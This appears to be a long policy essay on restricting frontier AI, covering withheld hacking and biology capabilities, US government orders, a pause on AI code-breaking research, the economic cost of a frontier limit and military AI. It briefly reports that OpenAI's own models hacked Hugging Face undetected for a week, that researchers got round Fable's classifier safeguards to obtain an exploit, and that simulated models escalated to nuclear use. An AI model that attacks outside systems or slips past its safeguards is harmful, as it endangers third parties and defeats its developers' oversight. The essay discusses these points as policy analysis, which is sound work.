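A binding limit would need an act of Congress, where AI legislation has largely stalled. Stanton (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* that this could change in January, when Democrats take control of both chambers. Their leaders have called for a bill, but President Trump has dismissed calls for regulation and could veto it.

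## Dangerous capabilities kept from general release

Congress has not limited what AI companies may build, but some companies now sell their models while withholding from most customers the capabilities they consider most dangerous, mainly advanced hacking and some biology. This is the narrowest kind of restriction tried so far on frontier AI. In 2026 the American government also stepped in, first to cut off access to two models and later, according to press reports, to halt a line of research.

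### Testing for a dangerous skill

Developers test for dangerous skills with a model's safeguards switched off, because a model that refuses a task may still be able to do it. In CVE Rediscovery, a test Anthropic uses, the model has to find software flaws already listed in a public catalogue. The developer then compares the results with a threshold it set in advance.

OpenAI's thresholds are part of its Preparedness Framework, an internal policy on dangerous capabilities. As OpenAI defines the term, a model is "Critical" for cybersecurity if it meets either of two conditions:

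- Without human help, it can find previously unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems and write working attacks that exploit them, whatever their severity.
- Given only a broad goal, it can devise a new kind of attack on a well-defended target and carry it out from start to finish.

A threshold of this kind covers any model that can do these things, however little computing went into it, and so avoids the main weakness of compute thresholds. But no test score translates directly into "many well-defended critical systems", so the company has to judge its own product. A poor result is also weaker evidence than a good one, since the testers may not have found the best way to use the model. OpenAI was cautious with GPT-6 Astra, announcing before it had finished testing that it could not rule out the Critical level.

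### One model, two sets of customers

Earlier in 2026 Anthropic let only a handful of organisations use its Claude Mythos Preview model, because it thought no existing safeguards were good enough for a wider release. Less than three months later it released a model of the same class for general use, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026).

The current versions date from November. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model, at the same price. Anyone can buy Fable, which has strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology. Organisations doing beneficial work in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos, and Anthropic decides whether to approve them.

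Fable's safeguards rely on classifiers, small AI systems that screen for potentially harmful requests and answers. In most Claude applications, when a classifier flags a request, an older model answers instead (Opus 4.8 for cybersecurity and Opus 5 for biology). Anthropic also keeps Fable users' data for 30 days by default to look for misuse, although some business customers are exempt.

Outside the restricted fields, ordinary users lose very little. In the results accompanying Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, Fable scored 74.6 percent on scientific research tasks with its safeguards on, and Mythos scored 75.3 percent. Fable also beat the competing models listed on two difficult programming tests. Anthropic took these measurements itself, but they are good evidence that a developer can withhold advanced hacking capabilities without making a model much worse at programming.

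The loss is larger in cybersecurity, and it has grown. When Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June, Opus 4.8 was its next-best model. In November, Anthropic still sent flagged cybersecurity requests to Opus 4.8, although by then it was selling better models and had upgraded Mythos twice for approved users.

The restricted skills are also spreading to Anthropic's everyday models, including Opus 5.5, which the company recommends for most ordinary work. The table gives scores in percent.

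| Test | Mythos 5.1 | Opus 5.5, safeguards off | Mythos 5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CyScenarioBench (cybersecurity) | 61.7 | 67.6 | 76.3 |
| CVE Rediscovery | 78.3 | 81.3 | 89.6 |
| Designing proteins that bind to a target | 79.1 | 82.6 | 85.1 |

With its safeguards off, the everyday model beat the previous restricted model on all three tests. Security teams now have to apply to use the advanced cyber capabilities of Opus 5.5 and even of the smaller Sonnet 5.5. A capability threshold can stay at the same level of danger for years, but more and more models exceed it, as with a fixed compute threshold.

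The safeguards also stop some harmless work. Anthropic said in its June launch announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), that it had tuned them conservatively and that they triggered in less than 5 percent of sessions on average. Most of those sessions were probably innocent. Suppose that one session in a thousand involved a real attempt at misuse and that the safeguards caught every one. If they triggered in 5 percent of sessions, 49 of every 50 flagged sessions would still be harmless. False alarms may also affect some users much more than others, since a security engineer could trigger the safeguards every day while a novelist might never do so. Anthropic says it has since made changes that substantially reduce false alarms in biology.

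### GPT-6 Astra's restricted skills

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. It was the company's first model at the Critical level and its most capable widely released model to date. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), the model can, with the right tools and access, find and exploit unknown flaws across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

OpenAI could do both because it separated the model from its most advanced cybersecurity functions. Before the launch, OpenAI said it planned to offer those functions first to a group of testers, then to more defenders through a programme called Daybreak Blue. Everyone else could use Astra for other work, so the Critical rating changed the terms of sale without keeping the model off the market.

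A developer that withholds a dangerous skill from the public still has to control it on its own computers. The worst incident of that summer came in July, when OpenAI's own models hacked Hugging Face, a company whose site developers use to share AI models. Limits on customers would not have prevented the attack. Astra was not involved, but one of the models responsible was unreleased, and OpenAI did not learn of the attack until a week later, according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI then stopped training new models for two weeks while it added monitoring and isolated its test systems more securely.

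### A voluntary framework and a compulsory order

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order on AI and cybersecurity. It gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency 60 days to develop classified tests of AI models' hacking skills, according to McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security*. The agencies also had to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model" and design a voluntary framework for developers to work with the government before releasing a model.

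The lobbying firm BGR (2026) puts the government's review window at 30 days. It describes the order as a scaled-back version of a draft that Trump rejected on 21 May, hours before he was due to sign it, reportedly after David Sacks raised concerns. The law firm Alston & Bird notes that the final text disclaims any authority to require licences or advance approval for AI models.

Because the tests are classified, outsiders cannot check where officials have set the threshold or whether they treat all companies alike. Officials have good reason to keep the test questions secret, since developers could train models on them, but that reason does not apply to the framework's procedures. Publishing the procedures would let other companies and Congress see what developers have agreed to.

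Less than two weeks after the order, the Commerce Department required Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic shut off both models for every customer to make sure it complied, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). Americans therefore lost access too, including the security teams that were using Mythos to find flaws in important software.

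The government acted after Amazon researchers found a way around some of Fable's safeguards. They got the model to identify software flaws and, in one case, to supply an exploit (code that takes advantage of a flaw). Poireault (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* that officials lifted the controls after 19 days and Anthropic brought Fable back with a stricter classifier. Anthropic said the classifier blocked the researchers' technique in more than 99 percent of cases but also flagged harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging.

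Even if safeguards block 99 percent of attempts, an attacker who tries 100 times would have a 63 percent chance of getting through at least once, assuming each attempt is independent. Real attempts are not independent, and a company that keeps records can notice a persistent user. Anthropic also said that whatever got through would not be detailed enough to help an attacker, and that government testers called the new safeguards "extraordinarily strong".

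Officials may also be blocking the release of some models out of public view. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, reports that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several. He does not name the models, so it is hard to judge how strict this review is. If he is right, developers have less choice about cooperating than the June order suggests.

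### The pause in code-breaking research

AI models have also become good at finding weaknesses in cryptography, the mathematics behind encryption and digital signatures. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described two results from Mythos Preview. One seriously weakened HAWK, a proposed signature scheme meant to withstand future quantum computers. The other was a new attack on a simplified version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type. Neither result put any working system at risk, so Anthropic could publish both.

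The cryptographer Matthew Green, quoted in Willison (2026), thought the timing was excellent. The world is replacing older public-key methods with "post-quantum" ones, and AI could expose weak candidates before anyone depends on them.

On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced in a joint statement that, while testing unreleased models, each had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had reported the weaknesses to the government and restricted access to them, and they declined to publish their methods. They said that the public faced no immediate threat and that the new American post-quantum standards were unaffected. VandeHei writes that the companies had not broken encryption but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power.

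The NSA responded by trying to restrict the research itself. A Reuters report in Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026) cites two unnamed people who said that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had all paused such work at the agency's request. VandeHei says it is unclear whether every laboratory did, and the joint statement did not mention a pause. The NSA was also considering rules that would

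- require American security clearances for sensitive cryptographic work in the AI industry,
- limit how far commercial AI users could search for weaknesses in cryptographic algorithms, and
- give the agency the first look at any significant finding.

Reuters could not establish whether these would be formal requirements. A formal clearance rule would be the strictest American limit on cryptography since the export rules of the 1990s, and it could bar some foreign cryptographers from seeing their own work.

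OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the government was right to make such decisions because code-breaking matters so much to national security. But the NSA has a conflict of interest, since it both advises Americans on protecting their communications and breaks foreign codes. Early knowledge of a new weakness would help it with both tasks, and the public could not easily tell whether it had delayed a warning to keep using the weakness.

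Shafi Goldwasser, who won the Turing Award for her work on the foundations of cryptography, supports careful disclosure but opposes slowing the research. *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) argues that people can trust a cryptographic system only after experts have tried hard to break it. She adds that nobody can confine mathematical discoveries to one country or a few laboratories, so a slowdown would not stop adversaries from making them. Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products, but her argument does not depend on its success. Anthropic and OpenAI cited her argument in their joint statement.

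The best argument for a pause is the risk of theft. VandeHei reports that intelligence officials feared China could steal the laboratories' work, and a spy cannot steal a discovery that nobody has made. Goldwasser's distinction between discovery and disclosure does not fully address this risk, because a secret finding can still leak. But a pause would not slow foreign researchers who work independently. One of Reuters' sources said the pause had already delayed Anthropic by nearly two months, and that some estimates put Chinese models only 90 days behind American ones. If those estimates hold for cryptography, a three-month pause could erase the American lead. Tighter security around the findings would reduce the risk of theft with much less delay, so Goldwasser's case against a long pause is stronger than the case for one.

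### The same flaw, two uses

Defenders and attackers both start by finding a flaw. Attackers then write an exploit, while defenders write a repair and often an exploit too, to prove that the flaw is serious. A classifier can tell cybersecurity from most other work fairly well, but it is much worse at telling good uses from bad within cybersecurity, because an engineer who maintains a program and a criminal who wants to break into it may send exactly the same request. In August, an industry letter described by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) predicted that AI attacks would become more numerous and more complicated because companies would keep building models that are good at both attack and defence.

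Anthropic and OpenAI partly get around this problem by judging the user instead of the request. This works well for banks, power companies and established security firms, which are easy to identify, but less well for volunteers who maintain free software, because Anthropic offers Mythos to organisations. It also repeats a weakness of the supercomputer export rules, which required companies to screen customers they wanted to sell to.

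Limits on Fable and Astra cannot stop attackers from using an open model, which they can run without any company checking their requests. Attackers might also get round the limits by buying access from an approved customer.

It would be hard to tell from the attacks whether the limits were working. If attackers used no new methods, the limits might be holding them back, since OpenAI's Critical threshold describes novel attacks. Or the attackers might not need better tools, because many systems were poorly protected.

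The limits can at least give defenders time to repair flaws before open models can find them, though probably less than a year. That may be enough for flaws in ordinary software, which engineers can often fix within days or weeks. Replacing encryption takes much longer. Anthropic and OpenAI had expected to need several years to move their systems to post-quantum methods, and are now rushing to finish in the first half of 2027. Most hospitals and local governments will probably take longer than two rich technology companies, so they could still be using the old encryption when open models can attack it.

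## How much of AI's economic value lies at the frontier

Withholding advanced hacking skills has little effect on most customers, because they can still buy almost everything else the model does. A law that stopped developers from building the next model would take away all of that model's uses. Opponents think such a law would sacrifice nearly as much value as a ban. Supporters think most of AI's value comes from models people already have. Both sides have evidence, partly because they often measure different things.

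### Value in use, frontier premium and future gains

The value in use is what people gain from having today's AI rather than none. The frontier premium is what they gain by using the best model instead of the best one the law permits. The future gains are what they would get from better models that developers have not yet built. A ban on AI would eliminate the value in use, which is what Koonin counts when he lists the benefits voters would miss. Under a limit on the frontier, people would lose the premium, which grows every year that better models don't appear.

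For a task i in year t, let F be the value of the work if people can choose any model that would exist without the limit, and P the value if they can choose only permitted models. Both are net of the cost of running the model, so a cheap model can be worth more than a better one. The cost of the limit that year is the sum over all tasks:

C(t) = Σᵢ [F(i, t) − P(i, t)]

Unless the limit makes permitted models cheaper, no term can be negative, because people could still choose a permitted model if there were no limit. The sum of C(t) over the life of the limit includes the future gains.

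Suppose that a limit lets people keep every existing model and that these models are worth $100 billion a year: $50 billion in routine writing and translation, $40 billion in programming and $10 billion in scientific research. Suppose also that, without the limit, newer models would add nothing to the value of routine writing but would raise the value of programming by 10 percent a year and of research by 50 percent. The table gives the resulting losses in billions of dollars. All the numbers are illustrative.

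| Year | Routine writing | Programming | Research | Cost of the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 4.0 | 5.0 | 9.0 |
| 2 | 0 | 8.4 | 12.5 | 20.9 |
| 3 | 0 | 13.2 | 23.8 | 37.0 |
| 4 | 0 | 18.6 | 40.6 | 59.2 |
| 5 | 0 | 24.4 | 65.9 | 90.4 |
| Total | 0 | 68.6 | 147.8 | 216.4 |

A one-year limit costs $9 billion, about 8 percent of what AI would have been worth that year. A five-year limit costs $216 billion, or 30 percent of what it would have been worth over the five years. Research accounts for only a tenth of AI's value at the start but more than two thirds of the five-year loss. If better models raised the value of research by 20 percent a year instead of 50, the five-year loss would fall by half, to $108 billion.

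The $9 billion figure also holds only if developers catch up as soon as the year is over. If AI stayed a year behind, people would lose $90 billion over the five years. The calculation leaves out any harm the missing models would have done, which the limit is meant to prevent.

The economic cost of a limit on frontier AI depends heavily on how long the limit lasts and on how fast a few demanding uses would have improved without it. Nobody can directly observe how fast they would have improved, but sales data give some idea of how much buyers care about having the best model.

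### What buyers pay for

Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025), in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, studied how businesses use language models through OpenRouter, a marketplace that gives developers access to hundreds of models through one connection. They combined its public price and usage data with an index of benchmark scores, given here on a scale of 0 to 100. The index covered just under half of the models, which accounted for 87 percent of the tokens. They checked many of the results against individual firms' usage records from Microsoft's Azure cloud service.

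Buyers abandoned old models quickly. The ten leading models of December 2025 handled about 60 percent of OpenRouter's tokens, and none of them had existed in February. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet that month, use of Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell almost as much as use of the new model rose. But Anthropic tends to charge about the same for a new version as for its predecessor, so customers gave up little by switching. The switch shows that they preferred the new model, but not how much worse off they would have been without it.

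Better evidence is that as prices fell, buyers on the whole moved to better models instead of keeping the same quality and saving money. In 2025 the price of any given level of capability dropped steeply, yet the average price buyers paid per token stayed roughly level, and the score of the model behind the median token rose from 30 to 44.

Users rarely chose the best model, however. In December 2025 the top model scored above 70, while nine tenths of tokens went to models that scored about 60 or less. The models used on Azure also scored well below the top. Programmers, who accounted for nearly half of recent OpenRouter usage, chose models with an average score of 51, compared with 47 for science, 37 for trivia and 32 for translation. Prices varied even more. Users doing search engine optimisation paid $1.40 per million input tokens, while those doing translation paid 17 cents. Legal users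 paid only 16 cents, so important work does not always go to expensive models.

Each extra point on the index was associated with a price about 4 percent higher, so a model that scores ten points more would cost about 50 percent more. Buyers who pay the extra must value the better model by at least that much more, and may value it far more. Token counts don't reflect these differences in value, because a million tokens of role-play count the same as a million tokens of drug research.

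Revenue gives more weight to expensive work, but it may overstate the value of closed models, because some customers pay for them when a cheaper open model scores better on benchmarks. *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy* (Nagle and Yue, 2025), which also used OpenRouter data, found that closed models handled 80 percent of tokens and took more than 95 percent of revenue, at about six times the price of open ones. It estimated that if all the customers who could switch to a cheaper and better open model did so, average prices would fall by more than 70 percent. Scaled up to the whole market, the savings would have been about $24.8 billion in 2025, with a range of $20.1–48.3 billion depending on the estimate of market size.

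The customers in that calculation paid extra for models that scored worse, so the extra money was not for frontier capability. They may have cared about privacy, reliability or a familiar supplier, or noticed strengths that benchmarks miss, but Nagle and Yue cannot tell which. The revenue of OpenAI or Anthropic does not measure the value of the frontier, because much of it probably comes from customers who would keep buying the same company's older models if it had no new ones to sell.

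Both studies cover a small and unusual part of the market. OpenRouter handles about 2 percent of the world's AI usage, according to Michigan Public's *AI tokens could become the kilowatt-hour of the AI age* (2026), and many of its customers are young software companies that can change models easily. The shares also change quickly. Tunguz's *The Thriving Ecosystem of Open Models* found that open-weight models handled 69.1 percent of OpenRouter's tokens in a later snapshot.

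Rising bills may explain some of that change. Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026) describes a company that accidentally spent half a billion dollars on Claude in a single month. Interconnects' *What comes next with open models* says businesses still find the top closed models better at most things but want to move repetitive work to small open ones that can be 100 times cheaper. The Toulouse School of Economics' *How should AI be priced?* presents an economic model that predicts a similar split, with low-value users moving to cheap open models and high-value users staying with premium ones. The frontier premium would then come mostly from a minority of tasks, as in the example above.

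The government's suspension of Fable 5 in June 2026 is a poor test of how much people depend on the best model, because the model had only just gone on sale. But DW reported that officials let a small group of American cybersecurity firms use Mythos again about a week before they lifted the order. Those firms were probably among the customers who had lost the most.

### Everyday models depend on the frontier too

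Anthropic recommends starting with Opus 5.5 for most everyday work, even though Fable 5.2 costs twice as much per token. Because this advice goes against the company's immediate interest, it is good evidence that many customers gain little from the top model. The table compares both models with Fable 5.1, which Fable 5.2 replaced. The scores are percentages reported by Anthropic, and the price of Opus 5.5 comes from *Anthropic*, a profile by the investment-research firm Sacra.

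| | Fable 5.1 | Opus 5.5 | Fable 5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price per million output tokens | $50 | $20 | $40 |
| Operating a computer | 83.5 | 87.2 | 89.3 |
| Software engineering | 56.3 | 62.3 | 69.9 |
| Business workflows | 31.4 | 42.5 | 51.4 |
| Scientific research | 52.6 | 58.7 | 74.6 |
| Remote freelance work | 17.9 | 21.3 | 41.3 |

Fable 5.2 is barely better than Opus 5.5 at operating a computer, but it scores nearly twice as high on freelance work. Opus 5.5 came out slightly ahead on one ranking of office work.

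But Opus 5.5 also beat Fable 5.1 on every test in the table, at 40 percent of the price. In the summer, Opus 5 likewise edged past the original Fable 5 on a general index at a lower cost per task, according to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*. A law freezing capability at Fable 5.1's level would therefore have kept Opus 5.5 off the market too. Anthropic's advice shows that the best model adds little to a cheaper one of the same generation, but it doesn't show that people would be content with last year's models, which is the comparison that would matter after five years of a limit.

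Falling prices are a stronger argument for a limit. Demirer and colleagues found that the lowest price of a model as capable as GPT-4 fell to about a thousandth of its original level in two years. The Toulouse economists report a smaller fall, about 90 percent in 16 months. Even at that rate, the price halves about every five months, so people would find new uses for a fixed level of capability long after developers stopped raising it.

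Du (2026), in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, found no clear decline in the price of flagship models, while prices halved every 1.1 years for economy models and every 1.55 years for mid-range ones. Models that reason at length before answering cost 31.5 times as much on average as those that do not. Companies that want the best model therefore keep paying a high price, even as last year's quality gets cheaper.

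Whether prices would keep falling under a limit depends on what else the law restricts. One estimate cited earlier is that a dollar buys about 1.3 times as much computing each year. At that rate, cheaper hardware explains only a 1.7-fold fall in price over two years. Most of the rest came from competition and from smaller, more efficient models. A limit on only the largest training runs would let developers keep making such models. MIRI's draft treaty sets a much lower limit and also restricts research, which would stop much of that progress, so ordinary users would lose more.

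### Adoption as the bottleneck

A better model is worth little to a company that has not yet learned to use the old one. The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI will change the economy slowly even if its capabilities improve fast, because organisations are slow to change how they work. They compare AI with electricity. Factory owners gained little from replacing steam engines with electric motors until they redesigned whole factories around electric power, which took decades.

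If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, companies still have years of gains to make from existing models, and a limit would cost little at first. They do not draw that conclusion. They oppose keeping powerful AI in a few hands and would rather make society better able to withstand misuse.

In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues that a country gains more from spreading a general-purpose technology through its economy than from leading the newest industry. In the late nineteenth century Germany led the world in chemicals, but the United States overtook the other industrial powers because it had more people with the engineering skills to use machine tools across many industries. The case shows why governments should care about training and infrastructure. It is weaker evidence that stopping frontier AI development would cost little, because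 machine tools kept improving as they spread.

The same bottleneck has appeared in software, the industry where AI has spread fastest. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found in 2026 that AI had raised coding activity by up to 180 percent but software releases by only 30 percent. Programmers also have to decide what to build, test it and get it approved.

A simple calculation shows what this could mean for better models. Let s be the share of the work behind a release that consists of writing code. If AI makes that part 2.8 times as fast and leaves the rest alone, releases rise by a factor of

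1 / (1 − s + s / 2.8)

This equals 1.3 when s is about 0.36. Under these assumptions, a model that wrote code instantly would multiply releases by only 1 / (1 − 0.36) ≈ 1.56, an increase of about 56 percent, because faster coding would not speed up most of the remaining work.

The weakness of this argument is that newer models do more than write code faster. Anthropic says Fable 5.2 can work on loosely defined projects for days, test its own work and coordinate hundreds of other agents. If so, a stronger model might take over the testing and planning that now delay releases, which an older model could not do however well a company adopted it.

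Evidence from business customers supports both views. Sacra reports that the consulting firm PwC cut an insurance underwriting process from ten weeks to ten days, the kind of gain that comes from redesigning the work. Anthropic has committed an initial $100 million to training, technical support and joint marketing with its partners, so it evidently thinks customers need help. But Anthropic's existing customers were spending about nine times as much as a year earlier. If spending is a good measure, that is very fast adoption, though the company that accidentally spent half a billion dollars is a reason for some caution.

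Slow adoption is therefore a good reason to expect that a limit lasting a year or two would cost little. It is a much weaker reason for a limit lasting five or ten years, because by then most companies would have learned to use the permitted models and would want better ones.

### Discoveries that would come later

The frontier premium is probably largest in scientific research, which barely appears in the sales figures. Anthropic has not disclosed any significant revenue from science. In September it reported that about 950 Claude agents had searched biological datasets for 21 hours and helped to identify an enzyme system whose function researchers are still investigating. According to Sacra, the agents used 210 million tokens, which would have cost $10,500 even at Fable 5.1's output price of $50 per million. That cost is almost no guide to the discovery's value, because some bacterial enzymes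 have become the basis of gene editing and most have no commercial use.

Mythos Preview's attack on the HAWK signature scheme is a clearer case. If the discovery had come a few years later, companies might already have built HAWK into their products.

Researchers seldom repeat their work with a weaker model, so it is hard to know which discoveries needed the strongest one. The gap in test scores suggests that some did. If a project required five independent tasks in a row, each with the success rates in the table, Fable 5.2 would complete it 23 percent of the time and Opus 5.5 would complete it 7 percent of the time. In real projects, a researcher can notice a failure and try again, but the calculation shows how a moderate lead on single tasks can become a large one in long projects.

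A temporary limit would delay most of these discoveries rather than prevent them. For a medicine that would save 10,000 lives a year, a five-year delay would mean 50,000 more deaths. But the delay might be shorter than the limit, because laboratories still have to run physical experiments and clinical trials. If they already have more promising drugs than they can test, a year with fewer new candidates would do little harm. A limit that exempted specialised scientific systems, as MIRI's would, could also preserve some of the benefit.

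This is the most serious drawback of a long limit, and also the most uncertain. Koonin's warning about cancer diagnosis and drug development is strongest here.

### What investors have paid for in advance

AI companies depend on future models much more than their customers do. Anthropic's revenue grew from $4.6 billion in 2025 to $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026, according to Sacra, but growth slowed from 144 percent in the second quarter to 47 percent in the third. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a commentary on the prospectus for the company's planned stock-market listing, Mowshowitz (2026) attributes the slowdown partly to a period when Anthropic's models compared badly with its rivals'. He also mentions seasonal effects and customers' objections to Anthropic's data-retention rules. Sacra says companies often use both Anthropic and OpenAI and move work between them as new models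 come out.

A developer's income therefore depends a good deal on how it ranks against its rivals. If a limit stopped every developer at the same level, none would lose customers to a stronger rival. But open models would soon reach that level too, and customers would have less reason to pay more for a closed one. Anthropic has already faced similar pressure, and estimated that price cuts lowered its revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters. Falling prices would protect users from the cost of a limit but reduce developers' profits.

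They have also committed to enormous costs. Tully (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, found that the original filing listed $630 billion in computing contracts, 70 percent of which Anthropic could not cancel. An amendment a week later raised its total purchase and lease commitments to $895.4 billion. About half of that is due before 2031, or about $105 billion a year. Third-quarter revenue was running at $68 billion a year, so it would have to grow by more than half to cover these commitments, before other costs such as salaries.

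Customers have promised little in return. Anthropic had only $13.8 billion in contracted future revenue at the end of September. An analyst interviewed in Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money* called its revenue "repeatable but not necessarily contractual". Sales of existing models might grow enough to pay its bills, since many companies are still learning to use them. Anthropic had $146.6 billion in cash, investments and available credit, about twice what it owed over the following year. It could probably survive a short limit, but a long one would put it in serious trouble unless its suppliers agreed to new terms.

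Mowshowitz sees recursive self-improvement as the core of the business plan in Anthropic's prospectus, and says the company expects to lose to its rivals without recursive self-improvement. On that reading, even Amodei's proposed waiting period would affect the core of the plan, although it would harm Anthropic less if every competitor had to wait too.

Chipmakers and data-centre owners are a step further from the customer. Nagle and Yue cite an estimate of $520 billion for AI infrastructure spending in 2025, more than 1 percent of American GDP. Tully puts chips and other equipment at about 80 percent of a data centre's cost, and Nvidia sells many of those chips long before anyone earns money from using them. Its sales therefore depend on what developers expect to need in a few years.

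Developers would still use their chips at first if training were limited. Anthropic was so short of computing in the third quarter that it spent $5 billion on expensive short-term capacity, and it could have used chips freed from research to serve customers. The limit might have little effect on Nvidia for a year or so. A longer limit would hurt Nvidia more, because developers that no longer expected to train larger models would order fewer chips once they had enough to meet demand.

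Some evidence suggests that stock-market investors care about the frontier in particular. *AI Premium* (Borri, Tsyvinski and Liu, 2026) compared companies' share prices with growth in AI usage, using OpenRouter's records of 380 trillion tokens from January 2024 to April 2026. A strategy that bought the shares most closely tied to AI usage and bet against the least closely tied earned 0.641 percent a week, or about 39 percent a year. The returns were large for companies exposed to the use of closed, frontier models. But those two years were a boom, and the same shares could fall as sharply if investors changed their minds.

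Adding these losses in full to the cost of a limit would overstate it. Share prices mostly reflect expected profits, so a fall in them would largely reflect the loss of future gains that the sum over tasks already includes. Other customers could still use the data centres that companies have already built.

Shareholders would still fight the limit. Tully reports that investors expected Anthropic to be worth $1.8–2 trillion when it went public. If a one-year limit lowered that by only a tenth, shareholders would immediately lose $180–200 billion on paper, while most of the company's customers kept using the models they already had.

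## How much of AI's military value lies at the frontier

Investors would resist a limit on frontier AI because they expect profits from it, and governments might resist it because they expect better models to help them win wars. How much armed forces would lose under a limit depends on the task. Most AI in weapons consists of small, specialised systems that don't need a frontier training run. Cyber operations benefit most from the newest general-purpose models, while intelligence analysis and planning use both kinds of system.

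### Six military uses

| Use | What small specialised systems can do | What a frontier model may add |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber operations | Exploit known flaws, spot unusual traffic | Find unknown flaws and combine them into new attacks |
| Intelligence analysis | Recognise objects in images, transcribe and translate | Compare many kinds of report and answer open-ended questions |
| Planning | Run simulations, calculate routes and timings | Draft and compare plans, direct other software |
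| Logistics | Forecast demand, schedule transport and repairs | Little, mostly help with unexpected disruptions |
| Drones | Steer and follow a target without a radio link | Little on board, perhaps more in design |
| Targeting | Detect vehicles, ships and radars | Sort and rank possible targets from many sources |

The case that AI's military value lies at the frontier is clearest in cyber operations. In *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security* (2026), the historian Niall Ferguson reports that Anthropic's Mythos Preview, then new, found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system common in firewalls. It also combined several flaws in Linux, which runs most of the world's servers, to give an ordinary user full control. Experts had studied both systems for decades, so hiring more of them might not have produced the same results. But Anthropic expected open-source models and foreign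 developers to match Mythos within 6 to 18 months. Attackers can also do plenty of damage with known flaws that owners have never repaired.

American forces combined small and large models in the war against Iran that began in February 2026. They used Palantir's Maven Smart System, which gathers surveillance data and helps choose targets, together with Anthropic's Claude. The Pentagon said American forces struck more than 2,000 targets in four days. Ferguson thinks press reports almost certainly exaggerated AI's part in this. He adds that the strikes quickly used up weapons that will take many months to replace. Finding targets faster is worth less when an army is running out of missiles. Ferguson also points out that Iran still closed the Strait of Hormuz with threats, mines and a few drones.

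More capable models are not always safer for planning. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes an experiment in which five language models, including GPT-4, played national leaders in simulated crises. All five tended to escalate, and most occasionally chose violence or nuclear weapons. In a later experiment with twelve newer models, better reasoning did not remove the danger. These were simulations with models that are now old, but they give commanders reason to be careful about handing over decisions.

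Logistics depends least on the frontier. American planners were already using an AI scheduling program called DART to organise transport for the Gulf War in 1991.

### Drones and "The LLM Mirage"

The model that guides a drone has to run on a small chip on board, because an enemy can jam a radio link to a data centre. Gupta and Reddie (2026), in *The LLM Mirage*, report that Ukraine's armed forces use models with only millions of parameters, about a thousandth the size of the smallest large language models. These run on Nvidia's Jetson Orin, a computer about a fourteenth as powerful as an H200. If the same ratio holds for total processing performance, the measure used in American chip controls, the Orin scores about 1,130, below every threshold in those controls.

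Training such a model also takes little computing. Suppose an image-recognition model needs 10 billion operations to examine a picture and three times as many to learn from it. Training it on 100,000 pictures, 100 times each, would take 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP. MIRI's draft treaty, the strictest proposal described earlier, would allow runs more than 30,000 times as large without approval.

Small models can still change a war by making cheap weapons more accurate. If $5,000 drones succeed one time in ten, destroying a $5 million tank takes an average of $50,000 in drones. If a better guidance model doubles their success rate, the cost falls to $25,000. Gupta and Reddie think this matters especially to the United States, which relies on expensive ships and aircraft. They cite Zhousidun, a Chinese collection of images for training a model to find the radars and missile equipment on American and allied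 destroyers.

The term "LLM Mirage" describes the belief that an AI system's danger depends mainly on the computing power that went into it, so controlling computing power is enough to prevent misuse. Critics who use the term would define a weapon by what a system can do and what its owner intends. Independent testers would check, for example, whether a model can design a new poison or recognise targets through electronic interference. If a dangerous system ran well on mid-range chips, officials would revise the export limits at once.

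The argument is convincing for drones and target recognition, but a few examples cannot show what share of military AI consists of small models. The DeepSeek example is also weaker than it looks. Gupta and Reddie point out that DeepSeek trained R1 on chips that complied with American rules, but those rules still allowed the H800, so DeepSeek's success partly reflects a gap in the rules. Gupta and Reddie's definition of a weapon also covers any model that can discover unknown software flaws, the task where frontier models have the biggest advantage.

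This evidence supports one argument against a narrow restriction and one for it. A limit on the largest training runs would not protect anyone from these drones. But armies could keep building them, so they would give up less by accepting the limit than the phrase "military AI" suggests.

### New models within 30 days

The American armed forces also want the newest general-purpose models. In a strategy memorandum of 9 January, the Department of War (2026), as the Trump administration calls the Defense Department, rejected models that are "months or years old". Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the department's AI office to arrange with suppliers to have the latest models in use within 30 days of public release, and made this "a primary procurement criterion". Microsoft had taken 18 months to make GPT-4 available in the government's top-secret cloud, according to Forecast International's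 *The U.S. DoD's AI Acceleration Strategy* (2026).

The memorandum also lists seven priority projects. At least three of them depend on large general-purpose models: software agents for battle planning, agents for office work, and GenAI.mil, a service meant to give three million military and civilian staff access to leading models. Others, such as faster combat simulations and competitions to find new ways of fighting with AI, could use many kinds of system.

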